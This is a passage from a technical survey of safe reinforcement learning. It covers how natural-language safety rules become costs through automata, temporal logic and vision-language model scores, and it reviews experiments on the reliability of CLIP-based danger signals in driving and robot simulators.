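Dong and colleagues also tested TTCT on LavaWall, the map on which POLCO became less safe. On this map, a wall of lava with one opening separates the agent from the reward. They had trained TTCT only on HazardWorld trajectories and did not fine-tune it, but a policy trained with its predicted costs had a violation rate about as low as one trained with the true cost.

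This is good evidence that the labeler can handle a new layout, but not that it can handle new hazards, because lava was in the training data. The result also can't show that TTCT transfers better than POLCO. Yang and colleagues moved a trained agent to the new map, whereas here only the labeler was transferred and the policy could learn in LavaWall.

Longer histories are another limit. In HazardWorld, TTCT's area under the curve first rose with trajectory length and then fell slightly. Dong and colleagues attribute the drop to the transformer's difficulty in capturing the whole sequence. The rule about grass and lava should be equally easy to judge after 20 steps or 2,000, since it requires remembering only a single yes or no.

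### Writing the memory down

A finite automaton stores exactly that. It is a machine with a fixed set of states and a table that says which state comes next after each event. For "do not touch lava after grass", three states are enough:

| Current state | Agent on grass | Agent on lava | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grass yet | Grass visited | No grass yet | No grass yet |
| Grass visited | Grass visited | Rule broken | Grass visited |
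| Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken |

The automaton for the 10-point health rule has five states. An automaton with 26 states is enough if the agent starts with 25 points, can lose 2 or 3 at a time, and can regain 1 at a time up to the starting maximum.

Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) built cost functions this way before POLCO, in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. A translation function turns what just happened into a symbol, such as "grass". The automaton uses the symbol to update its state, and a third function assigns a cost to that state. The policy receives the automaton's state as an extra input. This state contains everything about the past that matters for the rule, so standard constrained algorithms apply again. One of their rules for Atari games forbids dithering, defined as moving left, right, left, right or the reverse.

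They also had an answer to sparse costs. Each automaton state gets a potential Φ, which is higher the sooner a violation usually follows, and the cost of moving from state q to state q′ becomes

$$G(q') + \beta\,\big(\gamma\,\Phi(q') - \Phi(q)\big)$$

where G is the original cost and β here is a weight, not TTCT's threshold. Suppose both β and γ are 1, and the potential is 0.1 before the agent visits grass and 0.5 afterward. Stepping on grass then costs 0.4. If the agent can undo the danger, for example by regaining health, it gets a refund. TTCT's intermediate costs are never negative, so it can't give refunds, and an agent that takes a permitted risk and then behaves perfectly still pays for it.

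Quint and colleagues added the automaton's state as an input on 12 Safety Gym tasks with PPO-Lagrangian, which lowered violations on nine of them. The rule was about closeness to hazards, so the experiment did not really test memory. The dense cost helped less consistently, improving reward for a given level of cost only when penalties were small.

A system with an explicit automaton can also block violations before they happen. It checks which automaton state the agent's chosen action would lead to and, if that state is forbidden, substitutes the action the agent ranks next. This works only if the system can predict the symbol an action will produce, which is easy for a rule against dithering but harder when a car is skidding.

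Few people would write such tables by hand. Temporal logic is a more compact notation, with operators such as G for "always", and standard software converts its formulas into automata. The grass rule becomes

$$G(\text{grass} \rightarrow G\,\neg\text{lava})$$

or "always, if the agent is on grass, then from that point on it is never on lava". Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compile formulas like this into automata that output costs, with a separate Lagrange multiplier for each rule. They report consistently fewer violations, but their results on a task with colored zones are mixed. Their agents hit walls in 4.3% and 4.7% of cases, against 6.0% for PPO-Lagrangian and 3.7% for plain PPO with no constraint. The multipliers ended near zero, so the rules were hardly influencing the agents by then.

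### From events to symbols

The automaton solves the memory problem, but something must still recognize grass and lava, because an automaton can't enforce a rule about grass if no symbol stands for it. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) states the general requirement for the related case of rewards, where the labels must preserve enough of the history to determine the outcome.

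*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) learns the symbols from data. It trains a classifier to recognize simple facts, such as whether the agent is at a red object or a triangle, and then combines these facts in a reward machine, an automaton that outputs rewards. In one gridworld task, the agent had to visit a red, a blue and a green object in that order while always avoiding triangles, and it scored a perfect 1.00. The score was −0.14 when the rewards came from a network that was trained to predict them directly for whole tasks, with advance knowledge of the tasks.

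In a robot task, the agent learned to pick up three boxes in order, although no training trajectory involved more than one box. HazardWorld did not test such new combinations of known parts. The method can handle them because "and", "then" and "never" have fixed meanings, so it has to learn only the basic facts. But Li and colleagues did not compare their system with TTCT, and they wrote their instructions as formal expressions rather than sentences.

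Li and colleagues show that GPT-4o and o3 can translate plain-English descriptions into reward machines without being given any examples. Before training starts, a person can read the resulting machine and see whether the model confused "before" and "after".

*RM-VLM* (2026) uses a language model to propose the basic facts and write the reward machines, and a vision-language model to mark the steps in each recorded episode at which each fact holds. The reward machines specify tasks rather than prohibitions, but the same method could output costs.

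| Method | Labels it learns from | What a new rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| TTCT | Trajectories matched with the rules they break, cut at the violation | Possibly nothing if it resembles the training rules, otherwise new pairs |
| Low and colleagues | Accept or reject for trajectories or their opening parts | New verdicts |
| Quint and colleagues | None, because experts write the translation function and automaton | A new automaton, and new symbols if needed |
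| Li and colleagues | The truth of every basic fact at every step | A new formula over the same facts |
| *RM-VLM* | A vision-language model's own annotations | A new formula, plus annotations for new facts |

The labels in the fourth row are the easiest to reuse but also the most numerous. Li and colleagues generated theirs with a hand-written program, as Yang and colleagues did for POLCO's masks. Verdicts on whole trajectories are the most realistic labels to ask people for. Low and colleagues got useful results from 100 human-labeled trajectories per run in a small study of whether a running robot falls.

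### Histories on video

A system that relies on a camera can't be certain which events occurred, and an automaton can turn a brief detection error into a lasting one. If a detector wrongly reports grass on 1% of steps and its errors are independent, 63% of 100-step episodes will contain at least one false report. After the first false report, the automaton treats all lava as forbidden.

One remedy is to track a probability instead of a definite state. *NeuS-QA* (2025), which answers questions about long videos, turns labeled frames into an automaton with uncertain transitions and calculates the probability that the video satisfies a temporal-logic formula. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines the basic conditions directly on embeddings of what the robot perceives, without using symbols. Its monitor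 agreed closely with the ground truth on robot manipulation tasks, including for rules about sequences. Neither system trains an agent, though both could in principle provide the cost signal for training one.

*Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) does use video to train robots, but to define rewards. A vision-language model writes formulas about the order of events in a demonstration, leaving out all numbers. The system then uses successful robot trajectories to work out what "near" means. This would only partly help with the missing one-meter limit in LaMaSafe, because successful trajectories show which distances were acceptable, not where danger begins. The model must also report any important concept that its vocabulary lacks, which POLCO's robot version had no way to do.

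A system that works with video can still lack the memory needed to judge rules about past events. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a network that predicts future video frames to estimate the risk of a collision. This estimate is valuable for training robot policies, but it doesn't show whether the robot touched something forbidden a minute ago.

A system can detect current conditions and remember them, or it can learn to judge the history as a whole. The better choice may depend on how far back the rule reaches. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on images of a pedestrian crossing. One monitor estimated only the current conditions and assembled the history from those estimates. The other directly estimated how well the recent past satisfied each part of a rule. Both gave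 guaranteed bounds on their answers. The first monitor's bounds were tighter over short periods, but the second's were up to four times tighter over long ones.

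## How does a vision-language model turn camera images into a safety signal?

An automaton can record that a robot touched lava, but another component has to detect the contact. Labeled cells and descriptors both depend on the simulator's exact state, which a robot with only a camera cannot access. A vision-language model (VLM) can relate an image to a sentence directly, so it could replace the descriptor and also assess whether the scene looks safe.

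Systems commonly get a score from a VLM in one of two ways. They compare the image with captions using CLIP, or they prompt a generative model with a question and convert the answer, or the model's probability of giving it, into a score.

### Scores from captions

CLIP scores entered reinforcement learning as rewards. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded an agent according to the cosine similarity between an image of the scene and a text prompt:

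$$R(o) = \cos\big(f_I(o),\, f_T(\text{prompt})\big)$$

Here o is the image, and f_I and f_T are CLIP's frozen image and text encoders. "Zero-shot" means that CLIP gets no training examples from the task. The text embedding never changes, so the system computes it once. Each new frame needs one pass through the image encoder and a small multiplication.

Scoring frames by their CLIP similarity to a caption works better for a reward than for a cost. An agent can learn from a reward on any scale as long as better frames score higher, but for a cost, someone has to decide where on the scale a violation begins. This is hard with CLIP because its similarities can stay within a very narrow range. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, recorded scores over about 180,000 steps of a racing simulator. Converted back to cosine similarities, their scores for captions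 about danger average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.013, so a similarity of 0.26 means little on its own.

Comparing the image with captions of both kinds gives a reference point. *VLM-RL* (2024), a driving system by Huang, Sheng and colleagues, rewards the car for resembling a description of good driving and penalizes it for resembling a description of bad driving:

$$R_{\text{CLIP}}(o) = \alpha \cos\big(f_I(o), f_T(\text{good})\big) - \beta \cos\big(f_I(o), f_T(\text{bad})\big)$$

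The system combines this with information about the vehicle's state and trains the policy with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that has no cost budget. The weight β is therefore a fixed penalty coefficient that must be tuned, a problem constrained reinforcement learning was meant to avoid.

The captions describe scenes instead of stating rules. For the rule "Do not hit other cars", CLIP needs a description of the event to avoid, such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle". Tetteh and Fleming wrote that caption by hand, as part of a set of four captions about safety and four about danger for each environment. A language model could convert rules into such descriptions automatically, as GPT-3.5 did for Lou and colleagues.

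Some of the captions have little to do with safety. The safe list for the racing task includes "the racecar is making progress along the racing line", and the danger list includes driving in the wrong direction. The score rates the driving as good or bad overall, so it would be hard to tell from a bad score which rule the car broke.

### Scores from answers

A generative VLM can take the rule as part of its question. Tetteh and Fleming tried this with Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They asked whether each image showed "safe driving conditions", and then whether it showed "driving danger or imminent collision". Rather than wait for a written answer, they read off how likely the model was to begin with each form of "yes" or "no":

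$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{yes}} e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_{i \in \text{yes}} e^{\ell_i} + \sum_{j \in \text{no}} e^{\ell_j}}$$

where ℓ is the model's raw score for each possible first word. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30, "Yes" 0.15, "no" 0.10 and "No" 0.05, with the rest going to other words. The score is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. This keeps some of the model's uncertainty, which a plain "yes" would hide.

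Nobody has shown that the danger score is a probability of danger, though it looks like one. In the racing experiments, the average danger score stayed between 0.58 and 0.65 throughout training, while the final costs of the three runs ranged from 24.9 to 77.7.

Answering the two questions took about 110 milliseconds on a data-center GPU, compared with about 7 for CLIP. The simulated car chooses an action every 40 milliseconds, so this would be too slow for a live safety check at every step. It was manageable for training because the system queried the model only every eighth step and reused the last answer in between. Replacing CLIP with Qwen2-VL raised the average cost from 30.5 to 45.5, but with three runs each, the 95% interval for the difference is −9.6 to 46.9. The comparison can't settle which kind of model is better, because that interval includes zero and the two versions also differed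 in how often they scored frames and how they weighted the scores.

### VLM-Safe-RL

Tetteh and Fleming's main system, VLM-Safe-RL, adds a frozen CLIP model to PPO-Lagrangian. The policy drives using a list of numbers about the car and its surroundings. It never receives the images, and CLIP affects only what it learns.

For each scored frame, the system averages the similarities to the four safe captions to get u⁺ and the similarities to the four danger captions to get u⁻. It rescales both to lie between 0 and 1:

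$$r^{\text{vlm}} = \frac{u^+ + 1}{2}, \qquad c^{\text{vlm}} = \frac{u^- + 1}{2}$$

The prompt margin is the difference m = u⁺ − u⁻. A confidence gate κ then turns the margin into a weight, which determines how much of the safe score the agent receives as a bonus:

$$\kappa = \big|\,2\sigma\big(s(m - c)\big) - 1\,\big|, \qquad \tilde r = r + \lambda_r\, \kappa\, r^{\text{vlm}}$$

Here σ is the same function as in TTCT's cost, r is the ordinary task reward, and λ_r is 0.1. The symbol c is the center of the gate, not a cost. By default, s = 100 and c = 0.

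A frame might have an average similarity of 0.27 to the safe captions and 0.25 to the danger captions. The margin is 0.02, so s(m − c) is 2 and σ(2) is about 0.88. The confidence is 2 × 0.88 − 1, or about 0.76. The safe score is (0.27 + 1)/2 = 0.635, and the bonus is 0.1 × 0.76 × 0.635, or about 0.048, which adds up to about 48 points over a thousand such frames.

If the two similarities are swapped, so that the frame looks more dangerous than safe, the margin becomes −0.02. The confidence is still 0.76, because the formula takes the absolute value. The safe score falls only to 0.625, and the bonus is again about 0.048. The gate measures how far the margin is from the center, in either direction. This may have mattered little with the default settings, because the margin was positive in all 2,400 frames that Tetteh and Fleming sampled from their evaluation videos.

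It matters more for the calibrated gate that Tetteh and Fleming used in some racing experiments. This gate is centered on the median margin of 500 frames from a randomly acting car, so an ordinary frame gets almost no bonus and an unusual one gets a large bonus. On the track with the densest barriers, the median margin was 0.0144 in frames with a collision and 0.0195 in the others. If the gate is fitted to those frames, the typical collision frame gets a bonus of about 0.028 and the typical collision-free frame gets zero. The default gate correctly gives the collision-free frame the larger bonus, about 0.048 compared with 0.039. Tetteh and Fleming correctly report that the calibrated gate can pick out collision frames fairly well, but the system uses the gate to assign rewards, so it can reward collisions.

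### Three places for the signal to enter

A safety score can change the reward, the cost or the Lagrange multiplier. The next table applies each option to the example frame, whose danger score is 0.625.

| Where the score enters | What the system adds | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | the gated bonus, at each step | 0.048 |
| Cost | the danger score times a weight, here 0.5, at each step | 0.31 |
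| Multiplier | 0.01 × (average danger score − 0.5), once per update | 0.00125 if every frame scores 0.625 |

The most direct way to turn a caption into a constraint is to add the score to the cost, but the raw score makes a poor cost. If every frame adds 0.31, even a perfectly safe car accumulates more than 300 over a 1,000-step episode, against a budget of 25. The system would have to subtract the usual score for a harmless frame, and the scores vary so little that a small error in that baseline could outweigh the difference between safe and dangerous frames. *Seeing Before Colliding*, a version of the work that Tetteh and Fleming released in June 2026, reported that adding the danger score to the cost led to more catastrophic episodes than using no VLM, 20% against 13% in one racing comparison.

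VLM-Safe-RL uses the other two routes. The multiplier update from the first section becomes a response to

$$g = (J_C - d) + \eta_2\big(\bar c^{\,\text{vlm}} - \tau\big)$$

where η₂ is 0.01 and τ is 0.5. The second part is tiny. The gap between cost and budget, J_C − d, had a median size of 15.2, thousands of times larger than the VLM's contribution, and averaging over whole episodes would erase any advance warning anyway.

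CLIP therefore influences the car mainly through the bonus. The cost J_C still comes entirely from collisions recorded by the simulator. This is a sensible precaution, because a wrong CLIP score can't make a collision count as safe. But the captions no longer define the constraint, so the budget would still limit crashes if the captions about crashes were replaced with captions about puddles.

### Safer on hard roads, less safe on easy ones

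The main experiments used three settings of the driving simulator MetaDrive and one Bullet Safety-Gym task in which a car must reach a goal without touching puddles or a moving box. Traffic density and map size both increase across the MetaDrive settings. Crashes do not end a MetaDrive episode, so a car can keep accumulating cost. Tetteh and Fleming call an episode catastrophic if its cost exceeds 100, four times the budget.

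| Setting | Runs per method | PPO-Lagrangian | VLM-Safe-RL | Difference in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +18.7 (5.3 to 35.3) |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | +2.0 (−8.8 to 14.0) |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −12.2 (−21.8 to −3.2) |
| Bullet | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −0.5 (−3.1 to 1.9) |

With CLIP, the catastrophe rate fell by more than a third on Hard and more than doubled on Easy, with no clear change elsewhere. Tetteh and Fleming do not know why Easy got worse. All three Easy runs with CLIP did worse than their counterparts without it, although three runs are too few for a conventional significance test.

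The result on Hard is based on the most runs, and nine of the ten VLM-Safe-RL runs had a lower catastrophe rate than the matching run without CLIP. But in 28.6% of VLM-Safe-RL's episodes on Hard, the car hardly drove, with no cost and almost no return, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian. Excluding these episodes halves the difference in catastrophe rates, to about 27% for VLM-Safe-RL and 33% for PPO-Lagrangian. This correction is rough because the inactive episodes may have differed in difficulty, and most of them came from two of the ten runs.

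The bonus itself may have caused the inactivity. The gate was almost fully open in sampled frames from Hard, so a car could collect up to about 62 points over an episode from frames that looked safe, and a car stopped neatly in its lane may look very safe. The experiments don't test this explanation or separate the effect of the bonus from that of the gate.

Training the same system again gave noticeably different results. A second set of five runs had a catastrophe rate of 27.6% on Hard, much closer to the 31.6% for PPO-Lagrangian, and 25.2% on Easy. The direction was the same in both cases, but the size of the improvement on Hard is very uncertain. The test scenarios also came from the pool used for training, so these results don't show that the method works on unfamiliar roads.

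More specific captions did not clearly help. The catastrophe rate on Hard was 22.2% with only "the car is driving safely" and "the car is in an unsafe situation", close to the 19.4% with the full set of eight captions, so it is unclear how much the exact wording contributes.

### No warning before the crash

The original hope for VLM-Safe-RL was that CLIP would detect danger before the simulator recorded a collision. *Seeing Before Colliding* presented this as its central insight and showed a racing episode in which the danger score rose several steps before the cost. The September paper tested the idea on 360 episodes, half from a calibrated VLM-Safe-RL policy and half from a policy trained without CLIP.

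Tetteh and Fleming tested how well the danger score, the safe score, the margin and the gate predicted collisions. For each step without contact, they checked whether a collision followed within the next 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps (40 steps is 1.6 seconds). They then computed each signal's area under the curve for separating steps that preceded a collision from the rest. A useful danger score should have an area well above 0.5, but all 96 values across the four signals were between 0.149 and 0.497. Counting the steps elapsed in the episode gave 0.512 to 0.614.

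The danger score tended to be lower before a crash. The safe score was lower too, perhaps because a view close to a barrier resembles any caption about a racecar less well. A low score could in principle serve as a warning, but much of the pattern came from differences between whole episodes. To count as evidence of anticipation, Tetteh and Fleming required that, after correcting for those differences, the gate reach 0.60 at 20 or 40 steps. Even reversed, it reached at most 0.581. They did not run this test on MetaDrive, so CLIP may have given some warning there.

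The racing task is also a poor test of safety, because a car can look safe by barely moving. In 1,000 evaluation episodes, no policy completed even the first of the track's seven stages. Cars that moved further hit more barriers, and the correlation between average distance and average cost across the six methods was 0.978.

The bonus hid this problem at first. *Seeing Before Colliding* reported a return of 31.8 for its gated system, with cost within the budget, and called it the only method that combined substantive return with acceptable cost. The September paper shows that nearly all of that return was the CLIP bonus, without which the same system earned 0.06. The June version's other main result, a drop in catastrophes from 41% to 26% on MetaDrive Medium, also disappeared when Tetteh and Fleming trained new policies and evaluated them with fixed traffic and a fresh simulator for each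 episode.

### Where robot systems get their costs

Larger robot systems have the same gap between the sentence and the constraint. *SafeVLA* (2025), by Borong Zhang, Yuhao Zhang and colleagues, uses PPO-Lagrangian to fine-tune a vision-language-action policy for a simulated household robot. Its benchmark, Safety-CHORES, defines five kinds of hazard: corners, blind spots, fragile collections of objects, dangerous equipment and "critical points". These definitions belong to the simulated environment, so the cost most likely comes from the simulator too.

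*SafeDojo* trains a similar policy on the costs that its video model predicts, but a network must learn what counts as a cost before it can predict one.

*VLM-SAFE* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a VLM to score driving safety and keeps a separate cost from the simulator, which combines collision risk, time to collision, distance to other objects and lane departure. The VLM, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen-VL, receives recorded front-camera images and the car's speed. It first checks whether something blocks the view, then lists the objects in the scene, and finally gives a safety score α from 0 to 1. The prompt describes the scale, from 1.0 for an empty highway to 0.1 or less for an imminent crash or a blocked view.

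A second network learns to predict these scores, so training the policy requires no further calls to the VLM. The score then controls how strongly the policy learns from reward in each situation:

$$\tilde w = \big(\epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\,\alpha\big)\, e^{\beta A}$$

A is the estimated advantage of an action, or how much more reward it brings than the policy's usual choice. The small number ε keeps learning from stopping completely. In one published example, the VLM gave a score of 0.35 to a scene where a car approaches a red light behind another vehicle. If ε is 0.1, the weight in that scene is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.35, or about 42% of full strength.

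The factor is the same for every action in a given scene. It can make the car learn less from reward at the red light, but the car has to learn from the simulator's cost that braking is better than accelerating. The scale also measures how demanding a scene is, not whether anyone has broken a rule. A car waiting legally at a red light gets a low score because the prompt assigns red lights 0.3.

Qu and colleagues even use the simulator's cost to correct the VLM. They found that the VLM's score could stay high during a collision, so they cap it at 0.4 whenever the simulator's risk value exceeds 0.9. They suggest that the model is poor at recognizing simulated accidents and that a front camera can't show a car hitting from behind. The cap is reasonable in a simulator, but a robot that relies on the VLM as its only measure of risk can't use it.

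Adding the VLM to an otherwise similar system lowered the average cost in all six groups of driving tasks, for example from 21.6 to 18.8 on a four-lane road, but most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The cars also completed only 20% of the four-lane routes and 1% of the navigation routes. When Qu and colleagues tripled the traffic on the four-lane road, the driving score fell by 48%, compared with 59% for an earlier method without a VLM. This is some evidence that the system is robust to busier scenes, though the test kept the same kind of road and the same definition of risk.

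### A cost that does come from a VLM

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, come closest to building the safety signal from images alone. They use Qwen3-VL-8B to answer several narrow questions about each frame, because they found that a single request to rate its safety mixes too many things together. For obstacle avoidance, the questions cover five topics, and each answer is a number from 0 to 1. Hand-chosen weights then combine the answers. The scores for this frame are invented:

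| Topic | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest obstacle | 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Movement toward an obstacle | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Contact | 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hidden obstacles | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Room to maneuver | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

The total severity ρ is 8.8 out of 19. To find out how much severity is too much, the system uses one yes-or-no label for each recorded episode, which says whether anything unsafe happened. It copies that label to every frame in the episode and fits two numbers, a and b, so that σ(aρ + b) predicts it. The safety margin is

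$$\hat\ell = -(a\rho + b)$$

If a is 0.5 and b is −4, this frame's margin is −0.4. Negative margins count as unsafe, so the cost is 0.4. Copying an episode's label to all its frames is imprecise, since an episode that ends in a crash may begin with many harmless frames. But labeling each episode once takes far less work than providing the 49 labels per view that POLCO's interpreter needed.

Another network, the safety critic, learns to estimate the worst future margin. The policy learns only from reward in states where the critic predicts that the robot can stay safe, and only to become safer in all other states. The VLM is needed only during training.

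This reduced the total safety cost on all five simulated tasks compared with the *SafeVLA* method. Tayal and Nambi report an average reduction of 57%, though averaging the percentage changes in their results table gives about 47%. The two methods differ in both the source of the cost and how the policy uses it, so a separate experiment is more informative about the VLM. That experiment replaced the VLM's margin with a simple collision flag and kept the rest of the system the same. Each cell below gives the share of episodes that reached the goal without a violation, then the average safety cost.

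| Task | Collision flag | VLM margin |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, navigation | 0.31 / 2.80 | 0.54 / 6.90 |
| Household robot, navigation | 0.65 / 1.60 | 0.68 / 1.44 |
| Household robot, fetching | 0.60 / 7.14 | 0.49 / 5.50 |
| Robot arm, reaching | 0.25 / 1.20 | 0.45 / 3.50 |

The VLM margin led to more violation-free successes on three tasks, but its total cost was more than twice as high on two of them. A collision flag doesn't show how close an obstacle is, so the robot may learn to stay far away from everything. The VLM's graded signal lets the robot get closer, which helps it reach the goal but also makes some episodes worse.

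A fairer baseline is the true distance to the obstacle, which is graded and exact. Dong and colleagues' experiment did not include this baseline, but Tayal and Nambi include it for a simple simulated car. Using the true distance gave a success rate of 0.38 and a cost of 1.13, compared with 0.32 and 1.30 for the VLM. On this task, the VLM did slightly worse than a measurement the simulator could supply directly, but that is still a good result for a robot without that measurement.

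On difficult frames from just before contact, where the labels mattered most, the five questions gave an area under the curve of 0.512, barely above chance. A larger VLM then generated two more questions, about overlap with an obstacle and closeness to its edge, and adding them raised the area to 0.608. All of these systems use small open models, and a stronger VLM might do much better.

Tayal and Nambi also tested the trained policies with different colors and lighting. For the wheeled robot, changing both raised their method's average cost from 6.9 to 10.7 and that of *SafeVLA* from 14.6 to 22.7. The VLM no longer runs after training, so this tests whether the policy copes with a new appearance while the meaning of "unsafe" stays fixed.

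The robot arm receives instructions such as "reach the green target while avoiding the cylinder", which state a constraint in ordinary words. But the cost comes from separate, hand-written questions about the cylinder. If the instruction gave a new rule, such as avoiding a vase instead, the VLM would keep scoring the cylinder until someone rewrote the questions and fitted the margin to newly labeled episodes.

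## Do these scores detect the hazard that the sentence names?

A policy can crash less often after training with a safety score even if the score contains no information about crashes, so driving results can't show what the score measures. Tetteh and Fleming audited one such score, the CLIP prompt margin, in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, released in October 2026, a month after their paper on VLM-Safe-RL. They scored recordings of cars whose policies had never received the score, so the driving could not have been a response to it.

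### Scoring cars that never received the score

The main recordings come from the racing simulator, with the same eight captions as before. Ten policies, trained with three constrained algorithms, drove 60 episodes each. For three policies, the simulator also logged the exact positions of the hazards. Their 180 episodes include 130 isolated contacts, in which the car had touched nothing for the previous 20 steps.

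For each contact, Tetteh and Fleming chose contact-free moments from the same episode as a comparison, which removes the differences between episodes that had complicated their September test. They then measured how far the score 5, 10 and 15 steps before contact differed from the score at the comparison moments, in units of its standard deviation within the episode. Most of their figures are for the confidence gate, which rises and falls with the margin here because the margin is positive on 99% of steps.

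About 20 steps, or 0.8 seconds, before contact, the gate fell by 0.160 on its scale from 0 to 1, which is about 0.8 standard deviations. It then stayed level as the car got closer. The drop was almost as large, between 0.131 and 0.153, in comparisons limited to moments with a similar distance and direction to the nearest hazard, or a similar time to contact.

So the gate contains only a little information about a coming contact. With all ten policies, the drop shrinks to 0.447 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size means a pre-contact moment scores lower than a comparison moment about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

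### The barrier or the scenery?

The drop could occur because CLIP recognizes the approaching barrier, or because it recognizes only the general scene. All eight captions describe a car, and most place it on a track. A car that is about to hit something has often already turned away from the track, so its camera image matches the captions less closely, whether or not a barrier is in view.

If CLIP recognizes the barrier, the drop should be largest when a hazard is near or straight ahead, and the scores for captions about collisions should change most. If CLIP responds to the scene instead, the drop can occur while hazards are still far away, and the scores for captions about the track should change most.

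The results favor the scene as the explanation. The gate fell by 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest hazard was in the farthest third of distances, but by only 0.34 when it was in the nearest third, with a 95% interval that includes zero. The gate also fell more with nothing ahead of the car (1.80, from only eight episodes) than with a hazard within 45 degrees of straight ahead (0.79). Tetteh and Fleming did not formally test these differences, and the intervals for near and far hazards overlap slightly, so the evidence is weaker than the gap between 1.37 and 0.34 suggests.

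The individual captions fit the same pattern. Before contact, the images' similarity to "the racecar is off the track and unsafe" fell by 0.53 standard deviations, although it should have risen if the score detected danger. Similarity to "the racecar is centered on the track and driving safely" fell by 0.43 standard deviations. The two captions that name a collision without mentioning the track showed no clear change.

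### Changing what the captions claim

Tetteh and Fleming then kept the images fixed and rewrote the four safe captions. The third column gives the change in similarity before contact, and the last gives the correlation within an episode between the scores from the rewritten and original captions.

| Safe captions | Example | Change | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "centered on the track and driving safely" | −0.53 | 1.00 |
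| Negated | "not centered on the track and is not driving safely" | −0.51 | 0.95 |
| Absurd | "the racecar is made of cheese" | −0.36 (interval includes zero) | 0.74 |
| Unrelated | "a bowl of fruit on a wooden table" | +0.44 | −0.26 |

A set of captions and its opposite received nearly the same scores. For language constraints, this is a bigger problem than the weakness of the warning. A score that drops whenever a car leaves its line might still be useful on a racetrack, but it doesn't enforce any particular sentence if the opposite sentence would produce nearly the same score.

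In another test, Tetteh and Fleming removed the contrast between safety and danger by averaging all eight caption embeddings and scoring each image by its similarity to that average. Across nine policies, this score fell by 0.42 before contact, which is 73% of the 0.58 drop with the original safe and danger groups.

The 73% means that a score that doesn't measure danger gives most of the same warning. It doesn't mean that 73% of the margin comes from what the captions share, because the margin subtracts one group's similarities from the other's, and anything common to all the captions cancels out. If the similarity to every caption falls by 0.02, the margin stays the same. The margin falls when the safe similarities drop by more than the danger similarities. That is plausible here, because three of the four safe captions describe a car following its line, while two of the danger captions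 describe only a collision.

Dividing the captions into safe and danger groups does help. Of the 70 ways to choose four of the eight captions as the "safe" group, the original choice gave the third-largest drop, behind two that mixed safe and danger captions. The margin also clearly beat several general measures of how unusual an image is, computed from the same CLIP embeddings. It did not clearly beat two simple image statistics that involve no language. Edge density fell by about two thirds as much as the margin, and pixel variance by about half as much.

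### The useful camera changes from task to task

Tetteh and Fleming rendered each simulated state from four camera viewpoints, so the picture changed but the car's motion and contacts did not. They repeated this on two other robot tasks, CarButton1 and PointGoal1, using robots that acted randomly and captions written for each task. In these two tasks, a "contact" means entering a hazard zone. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% interval excludes zero.

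| Task | Agent's own view | Chase camera | Near overhead | Far overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | −0.447* | −0.140 | −0.080 | −0.049 |
| CarButton1 | −0.217* | −0.149* | −0.223* | −0.121 |
| PointGoal1 | −0.001 | +0.049 | −0.580* | −0.362* |

On the racing task, only the driver's view gave a clear warning. Tetteh and Fleming wrongly predicted that the other tasks would show the same pattern. In PointGoal1, only the overhead views carried a signal, not the agent's own.

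They suspected this was because PointGoal1's hazards are flat discs on the floor, which are hard to see from a low camera. To test this, they made the discs 30 times taller without changing anything else. The robot's own view did not become more informative relative to the overhead view, so this explanation failed too. Anyone using such a score would have to test it separately for each task and camera.

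VLM-Safe-RL used a top-down picture in MetaDrive, where the gate showed no clear change at any point before contact, across 416 contacts in 600 episodes. This casts doubt on an earlier explanation in *Seeing Before Colliding*, which attributed an apparent improvement on MetaDrive Medium to the fact that most frames before a crash show another vehicle. The paper also warned that junctions on Hard hide the other vehicle until it is too late. In later runs, however, the improvement appeared on Hard and not on Medium.

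### Why the danger score did not rise

How similar the caption embeddings are to one another probably explains part of this result, which comes from ViT-B/32, the CLIP model in VLM-Safe-RL. The next table gives their average cosine similarities, computed without any images. ViT-L/14 is a larger CLIP model that divides each image into 256 patches instead of 49.

| Similarity | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
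|---|---|---|
| Between two safe captions | 0.883 | 0.808 |
| Between two danger captions | 0.898 | 0.845 |
| Between a safe and a danger caption | 0.883 | 0.794 |
| Between the averages of the two groups | 0.962 | 0.913 |

In ViT-B/32's embedding space, a safe caption is on average as similar to a danger caption as to another safe one. The mean embeddings of the two groups are only about 16 degrees apart, compared with 24 degrees for ViT-L/14. When an image's embedding moves away from one group, it therefore usually moves away from the other too, and both scores fall.

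Tetteh and Fleming tested this by changing the captions and the model separately, using the same 71 episodes from the driver's view each time. The two labels are "safe driving conditions" and "driving danger or imminent collision", which are further apart in ViT-B/32 than the original groups.

| Model | Captions | Safe score | Danger score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | original eight | −0.53* | −0.23 | −0.85* |
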